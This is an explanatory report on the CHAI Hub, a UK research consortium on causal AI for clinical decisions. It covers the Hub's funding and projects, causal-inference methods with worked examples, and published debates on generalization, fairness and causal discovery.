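# The CHAI Hub's research on causal AI for clinical decisions

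## The Hub, its research programme and its case for causal models

The Causality in Healthcare AI (CHAI) Hub is a British research consortium that develops medical AI models which represent causes and effects as well as correlations. The University of Edinburgh leads it, and the other members are University College London (UCL), King's College London, Imperial College London and the universities of Manchester and Exeter. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funder, supports it with a £12 million grant (EP/Y028856/1), which runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2029 according to Imperial College London's *CHAI* page. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation* reports the combined funding for two Edinburgh hubs, at £12 million each, and UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*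 reports £80 million for nine hubs across the country. The Hub is unrelated to the US Coalition for Health AI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which use the same abbreviation.

Sotirios Tsaftaris, who holds a chair in machine learning and computer vision at Edinburgh, directs the Hub. Ricardo Silva of UCL, a specialist in causal inference, is the only person with the title of research theme lead. Hana Chockler (King's) leads the London spoke and Matthew Sperrin leads the Manchester one. Ben Glocker (Imperial) handles knowledge transfer, and Niccolò Tempini (Exeter) handles ethics. The Hub also runs funding calls for smaller projects. In November 2026, its *Supported Projects & Success Stories* page listed nine projects, on subjects ranging from blood clots in the lung to head impacts in rugby league.

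### Four challenges and five projects

The CHAI Hub's *Delivering World-Class Science* page sets out four research challenges. "Causality for ML" means using causal principles to keep ordinary predictive models reliable when patients, hospitals or measurements differ, and to address unfairness. "Large scale causal discovery" means inferring causal graphs from large, varied and incomplete data. The Hub's poster *Revolutionising Healthcare AI* (2025) gives gene networks as the example. "Causal representation learning" starts with images or text and tries to extract variables that correspond to causal factors, such as the influence of a disease on anatomy in a scan. "Causal reasoning for decision support" is about choosing treatments, for instance by combining trial results with routine records.

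Most of this plan is older than the grant. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) had already divided the field into causal representation learning, causal discovery and causal reasoning. Tsaftaris was the last author, and three of his co-authors worked at Canon Medical Research Europe.

In July 2025 the CHAI Hub's *Research flagships* page listed five cross-university projects. The Hub does not state which challenges each project addresses, but the projects' subject matter makes this fairly clear.

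| Project in July 2025 | Aim | Closest challenge | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem fingerprinting | Show how real differences between hospitals shift the data, and suggest how models can adapt | Causality for ML | Kept |
| Active causal discovery | Learn causal relations and suggest the next experiment in real time | Large-scale causal discovery | Replaced by "Causal agent" |
| Chronological causal discovery | Find causes in irregular health records that change over time | Large-scale causal discovery | Kept |
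| Stress test medical AI with counterfactuals | Try algorithms on "what if" versions of patient data | Causal representation learning, with a share in causality for ML | Kept |
| Meta-risk assessment | Combine disease risk models and reduce their uncertainty, using Scottish data | Causal reasoning for decision support | Kept |

The one substitution is a change of direction. Active causal discovery, which involved the Wellcome Sanger Institute, was about designing experiments to uncover biological networks. The causal agent that replaced it on the CHAI Hub's *Research projects* page is a large language model with tools and memory, intended to act as a tutor, discovery engine and scientific assistant. Causal discovery is still one of its functions, but the page no longer mentions a system that picks experiments. All five projects are described there as being at an early stage.

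### Graphs, equations and three kinds of question

The Hub's methods draw on a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the statistician Donald Rubin pioneered. Its simplest object is the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose severe illness makes doctors more likely to give a drug and makes death more likely, and the drug also affects the chance of death. The graph then has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → death, and treatment → death. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and death that would make the two correlate even if the drug did nothing.

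A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. Sanchez and colleagues write it as

X := f(PA, N)

where PA stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and N is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks a direction: the right-hand side produces the left, and never the reverse. They also assume that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that a change to one leaves the others alone. A lot depends on this. It is what allows an analyst to overwrite the treatment equation and still trust the equation for death, and it is also what would allow someone to carry the death equation to another hospital.

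Researchers can use such a model to ask three kinds of question. Association questions are about what tends to occur together, such as how many of the patients who received the drug died. Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, written do(treatment = yes), regardless of what the doctors would otherwise have chosen. Counterfactual questions are about one patient whose outcome is already known, such as whether a woman who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug.

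The first two can differ greatly. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 400 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 patients, 160 deaths (40%) | 100 patients, 50 deaths (50%) |
| Mild | 100 patients, 5 deaths (5%) | 400 patients, 40 deaths (10%) |
| All | 500 patients, 165 deaths (33%) | 500 patients, 90 deaths (18%) |

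The bottom row makes the drug look deadly. Yet treated patients do better in both of the rows above it. The reversal comes entirely from who gets treated, since four fifths of the treated group were severely ill to begin with. To estimate the effect of an intervention, one takes the risk within each severity group and weights it by that group's share of all patients:

- Everyone treated: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%
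- No one treated: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

So the drug lowers the risk of death by 7.5 percentage points, although the raw comparison suggested that it raised the risk by 15. A predictive model that had learned the raw association would be right that treated patients in these data die more often, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know how the drug would change a patient's risk.

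The adjustment works only if the hospital has measured severity and severity is the only confounder. If doctors also withheld the drug from frail patients, and nobody recorded frailty, then 22.5% and 30% would both be wrong and no one could tell from the table. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns the drug at random, regardless of the patient's condition.

Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the patient's noise terms from what happened, changing the variable in question, and recomputing the outcome with the same noise. Suppose a severely ill patient went untreated and died, and her risk of death without treatment was 50%. Suppose also that the equation for death contains a single noise term N, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a patient dies if N is below their risk. Her death then means that her N was below 0.5. Treatment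 would have lowered her risk to 40%, so she would have survived if her N was between 0.4 and 0.5. That is a fifth of the range from 0 to 0.5, so she would have had a 20% chance of living with treatment.

But that answer depends on the form of the equation. Suppose instead that each patient has two unrelated noise terms, one that matters with treatment and one that matters without. Then we can't infer anything from her death without treatment about how she would have fared on the drug, and her chance of living is 60%, the same as for any severe patient on treatment. Both models reproduce every number in the table. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them, because no patient is ever both treated and untreated. Sanchez and colleagues, following the statistician Paul Holland, call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". An answer is identifiable when the data and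 the stated assumptions allow only one. Here, that requires an assumption about the noise that cannot come from the data.

### The four claims

The CHAI Hub argues that models should incorporate both theory and observation, and that this will make them "more transportable, explainable, fair, and more directly relevant for decision support". Each of these four claims addresses a known failure of correlational models and needs its own assumption. Sanchez and colleagues made most of the argument two years before the Hub began, using Alzheimer's disease as their running example.

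Transportability concerns models that work where they were trained but fail elsewhere. Sanchez and colleagues imagine two hospitals that pool their brain scans. One has a large neurological unit, many Alzheimer's patients and a powerful 3-tesla scanner, while the other has fewer such patients and a more common 1.5-tesla scanner. A network can score well on the pooled data by recognising the scanner, but this shortcut fails at any hospital where scanner type and disease are not correlated. With a causal graph, developers can see the shortcut in advance and train the model to ignore it.

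This works only if the disease changes the image in the same way everywhere and someone has correctly identified what differs between sites. Even a model that uses no shortcuts can go wrong if the disease is rarer at the new hospital. For example, a test might be right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. When 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of the test's positive results are correct, but when 2% have it, only about 16% are.

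*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional case to show why diagnosing a data shift matters. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Analysts reweight the data to match the new patients, but this helps little because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. The paper, which all six of the Hub's leaders co-authored, acknowledges the weak point that causal graphs of real systems are "often misspecified or incomplete".

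The fairness claim starts from a similar failure. Sabina Leonelli, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Experts developing new world-leading AI solutions to transform healthcare*, warned that AI may pick up spurious correlations from historic data and so widen existing health inequalities. Sanchez and colleagues measured one such case, in which the disadvantaged group is the very old. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the brain, so a classifier that has learned to look only for shrinkage will mistake healthy old people for patients. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment by Xia and colleagues using a standard network. Of the people it flagged as having Alzheimer's, 91.4% of those aged 70 to 80 had the disease, compared with 75.5% of those aged 80 to 90. When they added synthetic scans to the training data, showing the same patients at other ages with the same diagnosis,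 the figure for the oldest group rose to 84.2%. However, the share of true cases the network found in that group fell from 97.1% to 95.7%.

That is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one attribute. The causal graph was also unusually easy to draw, since nobody disputes that age affects the brain and not the reverse. With ethnicity or income, somebody has to decide which group differences are artefacts of access and record-keeping and which reflect real differences in disease. The fairness claim depends on that decision being right, and the training data alone cannot show whether it is.

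"Explainable" has at least two meanings in the Hub's work, and they are easily confused. Sanchez and colleagues claim that causal models are transparent, because a causal graph lets people state precisely what they assume about the data, and a clinician can look at an arrow and object to it. A purely correlational model leaves those assumptions unstated. The benefit requires that the graph's variables mean something to the clinician and that the trained model follows the graph, since drawing a graph beforehand does not by itself make a neural network readable. Chockler's group instead studies which parts of an image cause a classifier to give its answer. Such an explanation can be entirely correct about the classifier without identifying what causes the disease.

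The treatment example illustrates the claim about relevance to decisions. Sanchez and colleagues call information "actionable" when it lets a doctor compare what would happen to a given patient under different treatments, and they point out that a system trained on correlations may not provide this even if it predicts perfectly. They list three assumptions for estimating treatment effects from ordinary records. First, there must be no unmeasured confounders. Second, every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors had treated all 500 severe patients in the example, the records would contain no untreated severe patients to compare them with. Third, "treatment" must mean one well-defined thing. An average effect can also hide differences between patients. The drug in the example saves ten in every hundred severe patients but only five in every hundred mild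 ones, and a doctor with a limited supply would want to know that.

I think this fourth claim is much the strongest, because it is partly a matter of logic. However much more data of the same kind we collected, the 33% and 18% would not answer the doctor's question. The claims about transportability and fairness are empirical. A causal model might transport better than a correlational one, or it might rest on a wrong graph and do worse, and we can only find out by experiment. The Hub's public statements do not always make this distinction. *Moving from Prediction to Action requires Causal AI*, the Hub's response to the UK government's AI for Science Strategy, makes the sound point that action requires causal knowledge, but it also promises that causal AI is "safe by design (avoiding hallucinations)" without arguing for it.

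### What the Hub has published

The CHAI Hub's *Publications* page held about 75 entries on 24 November 2026, dated 2024 to 2026. Several works appear twice, often as a preprint and again as a journal or conference paper. The two most common subjects are synthetic "what if" medical images, mostly from Glocker's group, and explanations of classifiers, mostly from Chockler's. Sperrin's work on clinical risk prediction also makes up a good share. Causal discovery, one of the four challenges and the subject of two of the original five projects, accounts for only about three distinct papers. Some entries are not obviously causal, such as a database of COVID-19 hospital records and an evaluation of breast-screening AI on 306,839 mammograms.

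Not all of this work can be credited to the grant. The Hub does not mark which papers acknowledge EP/Y028856/1, and some cannot have begun under it. *FairTune*, a method for fairer medical image analysis, appeared as a preprint in October 2023. *Pragmatic Fairness* dates from January 2023, and two of the papers on explaining image classifiers, which the Hub lists under 2025, first appeared in September and November 2023. The list on the Hub's *Delivering World-Class Science* page goes back to 2020 and includes Sanchez and colleagues' review and some of the investigators' best-known work on causal models of medical images. Those papers are evidence for the ideas and for the team's competence, but they are not results of the Hub.

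The clearest sign that the grant supported a piece of work is an acknowledgement that gives the grant number, as the Hub's own posters do. An author's affiliation is a weaker but useful sign. The 2026 paper on data shifts gives the Hub as an affiliation for thirteen of its sixteen authors, but it was missing from the November list. The list therefore omits some of the Hub's work, and it also includes work that predates the Hub.

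## Robustness and fairness when patients or hospitals change

### The invariance argument

The argument that causal models keep working at a new hospital depends on the equation for the outcome staying the same. In the drug example, severity and treatment were the only direct causes of death. If a second hospital has the same mix of patients but gives the drug by coin toss, the death rate falls from 33% to 22.5% among treated patients and rises from 18% to 30% among untreated patients. A model that predicts death from treatment alone will be badly wrong there, but one that also uses severity will still be right, because the drug and the disease work as they did before.

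If a model's inputs include every direct cause of an outcome, and the mechanism that turns those causes into the outcome stays the same (including its noise), then the outcome's distribution given its causes is the same in every setting. It doesn't change when doctors prescribe differently or hospitals buy new scanners.

A worst-case guarantee follows, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out. Let Q be any distribution that someone could produce by setting the input features to new values. The causal predictor is the function f that minimises

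max over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))]

which is the average error in the worst such setting. A model that relies on a shortcut such as the type of scanner has no such guarantee. The guarantee requires all the direct causes to be among the features, and the new hospital must differ only in ways that amount to interventions on those features. Hidden confounders can break it, and so can a change in the disease itself.

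The guarantee also covers only the worst case. Symptoms are effects of a disease, so a purely causal model of pneumonia would have to leave out the patient's cough. That loses a lot of useful information if a cough means much the same at every hospital that will use the model.

### A test on 16 datasets

Nastl and Hardt doubted that real data meet these conditions. They took 16 classification tasks, half about health or health care (such as diabetes, sepsis, readmission and deaths in hospital) and the rest about topics such as income and voting. Each dataset had several domains, so they could train a model in one or more and test it in another. The domains were racial groups for diabetes, bands of body mass index for high blood pressure, and types of insurance for deaths in hospital. These domains separate groups of patients rather than hospitals, which limits what a hospital can conclude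 from the results.

The researchers sorted the features by hand, using published research and, for the intensive-care data, a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The "arguably causal" set added features that might be causes but might also be effects, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome. For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body mass index was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

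In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were the most accurate both in the training domains and in the new one, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The causal models did not lose less accuracy in the new domain, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Training methods designed to find invariant relations, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried moving single features between categories and drawing 500 random subsets of features per task, and the only exceptions came from a dataset about students' answers in an online learning tool.

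In the hospital mortality task, the causal set is a weak test of causal models. It has only five features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The full set has 7,491, mostly measurements of vital signs and blood tests repeated over 24 hours. The model trained on the causal set in effect predicted that everyone would survive. It had no information about how ill the patients were, which is surely a direct cause of death, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to do well. The arguably causal set is a fairer test. It has 1,445 features, including blood pressure, lactate and level of consciousness, and it still did not beat the full set.

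Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and dispute only that its assumptions hold in data like these. They conclude that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to find real datasets where the techniques perform better, and they suggest looking at two medical cases. In one, hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A model trained on those records could rate patients with asthma as low-risk and recommend treating them at home. In the other, models trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 did much worse after the record system changed in 2008, but they continued to perform well when researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts chosen by experts.

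Until someone produces such a dataset, a hospital has little reason to prefer a prediction model for using only causes of the outcome as inputs. Accuracy on the hospital's own recent patients is a better guide.

### The Hub's reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), including Tsaftaris and Silva, replied for the Hub in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst: income, public health insurance and voting. Many features labelled causal showed large concept shift. For example, place of birth and race had a different relation to income in New England than in the rest of the United States. Many non-causal features showed almost no concept shift, so a model that included them would do better. Since a causal mechanism should stay the same, Machlanski and colleagues inferred that the labels were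 wrong or that there were hidden confounders.

A third possibility is that a real cause looks unstable in the plots because they give a value for each feature separately. In the drug example, the death rate among treated patients changed at the second hospital, even though treatment is a real cause. The theory implies a stable relation only between the outcome and all of its direct causes together.

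To show that causal features can win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from an equation that in its simplest form is

y = x + s·r + noise

They call x the causal feature and r the non-causal one, and s controls how r relates to y. They trained their models at s = 1 and tested them at s = 1 and s = −1. Suppose x, r and the noise are independent, each with variance 1. A linear model that uses both features learns to predict x + r. At a new value of s, its error is (s − 1)·r plus the noise, so its mean squared error is (s − 1)² + 1. A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of s² + 1.

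| s in the new setting | Error with both features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

So x alone does better only when s is below 0.5, meaning r has lost more than half of its original effect. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

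Calling r non-causal here is odd because the formula, read as a structural equation, makes r a direct cause of y. Changing s would then change the mechanism that produces y, so the invariance argument would not apply. Adding a hidden variable fixes the example. Let y = x + u + noise, where u is not recorded, and let r be a reading of u that one hospital stores with its sign reversed (r = s·u, where s is 1 or −1). The errors at s = 1 and s = −1 are the same as before, but r is now only a marker of u, and the mechanism that produces y never changes.

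The reply plausibly explains why the causal features did worse, but it does not meet the demand for real datasets where causal methods do better. It reuses three of Nastl and Hardt's datasets, none of them clinical, and the only case where a causal model does better uses simulated data. The two sides also agree more than the reply's tone suggests. Machlanski and colleagues write that the results suggest "the assumptions of causal generalization do not hold", which is close to what Nastl and Hardt had concluded. The useful lesson for a hospital is to check whether a model's main inputs relate to the outcome locally as they did in the training data, whether or not those inputs are labelled causal. This check requires some local records with known outcomes.

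### Hidden confounders

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, attribute the whole pattern to hidden confounders (*When Shift Happens*, 2025; final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR, 2026). If such a confounder is more common at one hospital than at another, the relation between inputs and outcome will differ between them even if every mechanism is the same.

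In one of their simulations, y rises with x in every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that y falls as x rises. Giving the model summary statistics about each setting, such as the local average of x, corrected the direction. Adding a feature that carries information about the confounder helped further. Such a proxy partly replaces the missing confounder, even though it does not cause the outcome. In predicting heart disease, for example, a patient's postcode may carry information about diet and smoking that the hospital never recorded.

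The evidence from real data is less convincing. With XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, average accuracy in new settings was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all of the improvement came from features that may well be causes. With a neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set (73.8% against 73.3%). The lower accuracy with only causal features seems to come more from leaving out real causes than from losing a large benefit from proxies.

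Reddy and colleagues also report large concept shifts in real datasets, 2.03 for hospital readmission and 2.13 for diabetes, as a sign of hidden confounding. Those figures can't be right, because they are supposed to measure how much information the setting adds about the outcome once the features are known, and a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit. Even a correct measurement would not distinguish a hidden confounder from a real change in the mechanism.

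If their general argument is right, though, a hospital should not remove useful inputs just because they are not causes, and should expect a model to need some adjustment to local data.

In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024), Yu, Zhou and colleagues, with Silva as last author, presented a method intended to make a language model less sensitive to hidden confounders. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. The method uses two copies of BERT, an older language model, and trains only one of them on the task. It then learns a set of features on which both copies agree, which are meant to be stable. It takes a second set from the model's lowest layer, where surface cues such as particular words are easiest to find. To classify a text, the system combines that text's stable features with surface features from other texts, repeats this 20 times and averages the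 predictions, so the text's own surface cues have much less influence. This approximates an intervention on the text under an assumed causal graph, though the researchers do not claim that the graph is literally true of language.

The researchers used Amazon and Yelp reviews, not clinical data. They planted a false cue, such as a string naming the website, that matched the sentiment of 90% of the training reviews. When the cue matched only 10% of the test reviews, ordinary training scored 37.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, and causal fine-tuning scored 49.2. That is a large gain, but random guessing would do about as well at telling good reviews from bad ones. Averaging the model's weights over the course of training, a simple non-causal technique, scored 47.4.

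In another experiment, the false cues were common words such as "and" and "the". Weight averaging beat causal fine-tuning there, by 59.8 to 56.4 on Amazon reviews at the strongest shift. Causal fine-tuning did better only when the researchers made the planted cue four or eight times as intense, and at eight times the difference at the strongest shift was less than 0.1 points. Its advantage over ordinary training also disappeared with enough training data. A hospital would need to see a model tested on clinical notes before using it to read them.

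### Where unfairness comes from

The same problem affects fairness within a single hospital, because the relation between a scan and a diagnosis can differ between groups of patients. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), from Glocker's group, classifies dataset bias by its causes. It appeared as a preprint before the Hub's grant began and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. The paper calls a dataset unbiased if signs of the patient's group in an image add nothing to a prediction that already uses the signs of disease. A dataset can fail this test in three ways.

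| Type of disparity | What differs between groups | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age | Unequal access to skin clinics affects who appears in the data |
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Doctors in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage |
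| Annotation | How people or software assign labels | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels English reports more accurately than Spanish ones |

The data alone are not enough to separate legitimate differences from unfair ones, so someone has to decide whether a difference should persist when the model is in use. If it should, ordinary training is probably appropriate, and hiding age from an Alzheimer's model would make it worse. If it should not, the remedy depends on the type of difference. More data or reweighting may correct unequal prevalence, while unequal presentation may require better scans. Inconsistent labels make even the test results unreliable, so the hospital may have to label the images again. A hospital should ask a supplier how it collected and labelled its training images, because a fairness score alone will not show which of these problems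 the model has.

One popular remedy is fair representation learning, which trains a network so that its internal features contain no information about the patient's group. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), which acknowledges the Hub's grant, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this cannot improve accuracy when the patients the model is used on resemble those in the training data. The proof assumes an ideally trained network, which uses information about group only if it improves predictions. Removing that information therefore either makes the model less accurate on similar patients or has no effect.

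They also tested the method on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, in 660 training runs covering 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. When the training and test data were alike, accuracy stayed about the same or fell for both groups in every combination. They then added each type of bias to one group's training data and tested on unaltered data. The method helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias was in presentation and a network could easily tell the groups apart from their images. When the groups were hard to tell apart, both groups did substantially worse.

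These results go against some of the group's earlier advice. In *No Fair Lunch*, the group suggested fair representations for unequal prevalence and doubted that anything short of better data would fix unequal presentation. The planted biases may not resemble real ones, and a proper test is hard to arrange because it needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone who had the unbiased data could train on that instead. Still, a hospital should be wary of a diagnostic model marketed as unable to detect race or sex, because such a model can be more accurate only if the training data contain a bias that is absent among the hospital's own patients.

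### Measuring the benefit to each group

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, compare how much good a model does for each group. Sperrin is the last author, and they too acknowledge the Hub's grant. Their measure is

sNB = 1 − π + (λ/N) × [TP − FP × t/(1 − t)]

Here π is the share of the group who will develop the disease without treatment, and N is the group's size. TP and FP are the numbers of people the model flags correctly and incorrectly. The threshold t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure).

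For diabetes prevention, t is set at 15% and λ at 0.58, so a false alarm lowers the score about 0.18 times as much as a correct referral raises it. In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 100 will develop diabetes, a model that flags 150 people and is right about 60 of them raises the group's score from 0.900 to about 0.926.

The researchers applied this to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health database. With no prevention programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48 points. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated the risk for Asian participants, and their 55-point gain shrank by 32 points. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but only by making both groups worse off. Hospitals should therefore compare each group's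 score as well as the gap.

The measure needs no causal graph, although λ is a causal quantity that has to come from trials or similar evidence. It assumes recorded diagnoses are accurate, so if doctors miss more diabetes in one ethnic group, that group will look healthier than it is. In this example the researchers used the same λ for everyone, so the scores would also be misleading if the programme worked better for some groups than for others.

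A hospital with unlimited capacity can choose the best model for each group, but one with limited capacity may have to favour one group over another. In a second example, on lung cancer screening, the researchers supposed that a health service could scan only 3% of people. Varying the risk thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else changed the most deprived fifth's score by up to 4.2 points per 10,000 people, but the overall score by only 0.8. A health service in that position could give priority to deprived patients with little loss of total benefit.

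## Learning causal graphs and generating counterfactual images

### Why the same data fit several graphs

The calculations in the drug example used an existing causal graph. In causal discovery, researchers try to infer the graph's arrows from data alone.

Suppose infection raises a patient's temperature, temperature raises heart rate, and infection affects heart rate in no other way. Among patients with the same temperature, infection and heart rate will then be unrelated. The same pattern would appear if both causal arrows were reversed, or if temperature affected both infection and heart rate. A doctor would reject those two graphs at once, but an algorithm that has only data on these three variables cannot, however many patients the data cover. It could rule out a graph in which infection and heart rate both affect temperature, because infection and heart rate would then be unrelated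 overall but related among patients with the same temperature. With only two variables, an algorithm can never determine the direction from the data alone.

Researchers therefore add assumptions. Most methods assume that the data include every confounder, and that two variables that look unrelated have no arrow between them, rather than two effects that happen to cancel out. With time series, researchers can also assume that causes come before effects, which rules out every arrow into the past. Granger causality, the oldest method for time series, looks for variables whose past values help to predict another variable, but it can still mistake a predictor for a cause. If an unrecorded infection raises temperature at noon and lowers blood pressure at two o'clock, temperature will help to predict blood pressure without affecting it.

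Another option is to restrict the form of the equations. If an effect equals a curved function of its cause plus independent noise, the data usually contain evidence of which variable is the cause.

### From time series to a graph

*Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (Sanchez, Machlanski and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOTS, a method based on that assumption. The Hub's grant supported the work. DOTS takes a table with one row per time step, where each row holds every variable's current value and its values at the previous few steps. For example, three vital signs with two earlier readings of each give nine columns, and DOTS treats each column as a separate variable.

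The next task is to order the columns so that causes come before effects. DOTS works from the end, looking for a column that affects none of the others. Suppose y = f(x) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Then

log p(x, y) = log p(x) − (y − f(x))² / 2σ² + constant

The second derivative of this with respect to y is −1/σ² in every row. The second derivative with respect to x contains f′(x)², so it varies from row to row when f is curved. The column whose second derivative varies least is therefore the effect. DOTS puts it last, masks it and repeats the search among the remaining columns. If f were a straight line and x were Gaussian too, both second derivatives would be constant and the method could not find the causal direction.

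The true density p is unknown, so DOTS estimates its derivatives with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from data. To do that well, the network has to learn the first derivative of the log density, which gives the direction in which it rises from any point. Differentiating the network gives the second derivative. The same network works at many noise levels, and more noise hides more detail until only broad patterns remain. Different levels can therefore produce different orderings without retraining.

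A single ordering allows too many arrows. If A affects B and C, which do not affect each other, then A-B-C and A-C-B are both valid orderings. A-B-C alone would allow an arrow from B to C, but A-C-B excludes it. The arrows that every valid ordering allows are exactly the direct and indirect influences in the true graph. DOTS has only a sample of orderings, so it keeps the arrows that a large enough share of them allow and drops any that point back in time. A regression step then removes an arrow if the variable at its start does not help predict the one at its end once the latter's other causes are known, which should eliminate the indirect arrows. In tests on a small graph, four orderings did much better than one, and using more than 15 brought no further gain.

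On simulated data with three to six variables, DOTS had an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.63 for the best competing method. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the method finds, and its maximum is 1. The simulations used nonlinear relationships that stayed the same over time, which suits DOTS.

The results on more realistic data are much weaker. The CausalTime benchmark has one dataset with 20 intensive-care variables and one each on air quality and traffic. Averaged over the three, DOTS scored 0.451, TiMINo (a method from 2013) scored 0.441 and VARLiNGAM (from 2010) scored 0.437. DOTS was not the best on any of them. On the intensive-care data, it scored 0.548 and TiMINo scored 0.553. If a method's false arrows and missed arrows are about equally common, a score of 0.55 means about 45% of the arrows it reports are wrong. These scores also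 leave out the timing of each effect, which makes the task easier.

Sanchez and colleagues call this benchmark real-world data, but *One Thing Leads to Another*, a Hub tutorial by Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) with some of the same authors, classes it as semi-synthetic. A generative model imitates the real recordings while following a known graph. Some compromise like this is hard to avoid, since nobody knows the true causal graph of an intensive-care patient.

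### What patient records still prevent

The tutorial leaves out methods for missing data, irregular sampling and relations that change over time. Hospital records have all three problems. Nurses take readings more often when a patient gets worse, so the timing of a measurement depends on the patient's condition. The Hub's chronological discovery project aims to handle such records, but DOTS assumes evenly spaced readings and fixed relations.

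Evenly spaced readings can still give misleading results if the interval between them is wrong. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) simulated a signal that affects another about 50 time steps later. Granger tests that covered fewer than 50 past steps could not reliably detect the effect. The researchers then thinned the data and used a test that covered the past five of the new, longer steps. The test worked best when the delay fell within those five steps, which here means keeping between one reading in ten and one in fifty. Newer machine-learning methods were sensitive to the same settings. Analysts have no sure way to choose these settings without knowing the delay, which is often part of what they want to find out.

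Slow sampling can also produce false arrows. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one variable affects another only through a third. If the recording skips every second time step, the first variable seems to affect the second directly. A doctor might then try to control two things when controlling one would be enough. If a drug acts within an hour but the laboratory measures its effect once a day, cause and effect appear in the same row, so the data don't show which came first.

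Hidden confounders are an even harder problem. Butler and colleagues call the assumption that there are none "entirely untestable" and consider it least defensible in intensive care, where relations between variables may also change as a disease progresses. Some methods allow for hidden confounders and mark the affected pairs of variables with a double-headed arrow. However, these methods need much more computing, usually handle only a modest number of variables, and don't identify the confounder, so an analyst cannot use the resulting graph directly to estimate a treatment's effect.

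For now, a graph learned from hospital records is best treated as a list of hypotheses for clinicians to check. The discovery algorithms that Nastl and Hardt used either failed to run on real data or selected features no better than those picked by hand.

### Finding causal variables in images

DOTS starts with meaningful columns such as heart rate. But a scan consists of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything clinically relevant, so causal representation learning must first recover factors such as brain shrinkage.

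The identifiability problem is worse here than it was for graphs. Suppose a network describes each brain scan with two independent Gaussian numbers, one for shrinkage and one for head size, and a decoder turns them into an image. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers that each mix shrinkage with head size. The new numbers are still independent and Gaussian, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce exactly the same images, so even an infinite number of scans could not show which description is causal. Some models can recover the hidden factors, although not their order, if the network also has other recorded variables, such as age, and the distribution of the factors changes enough with them.

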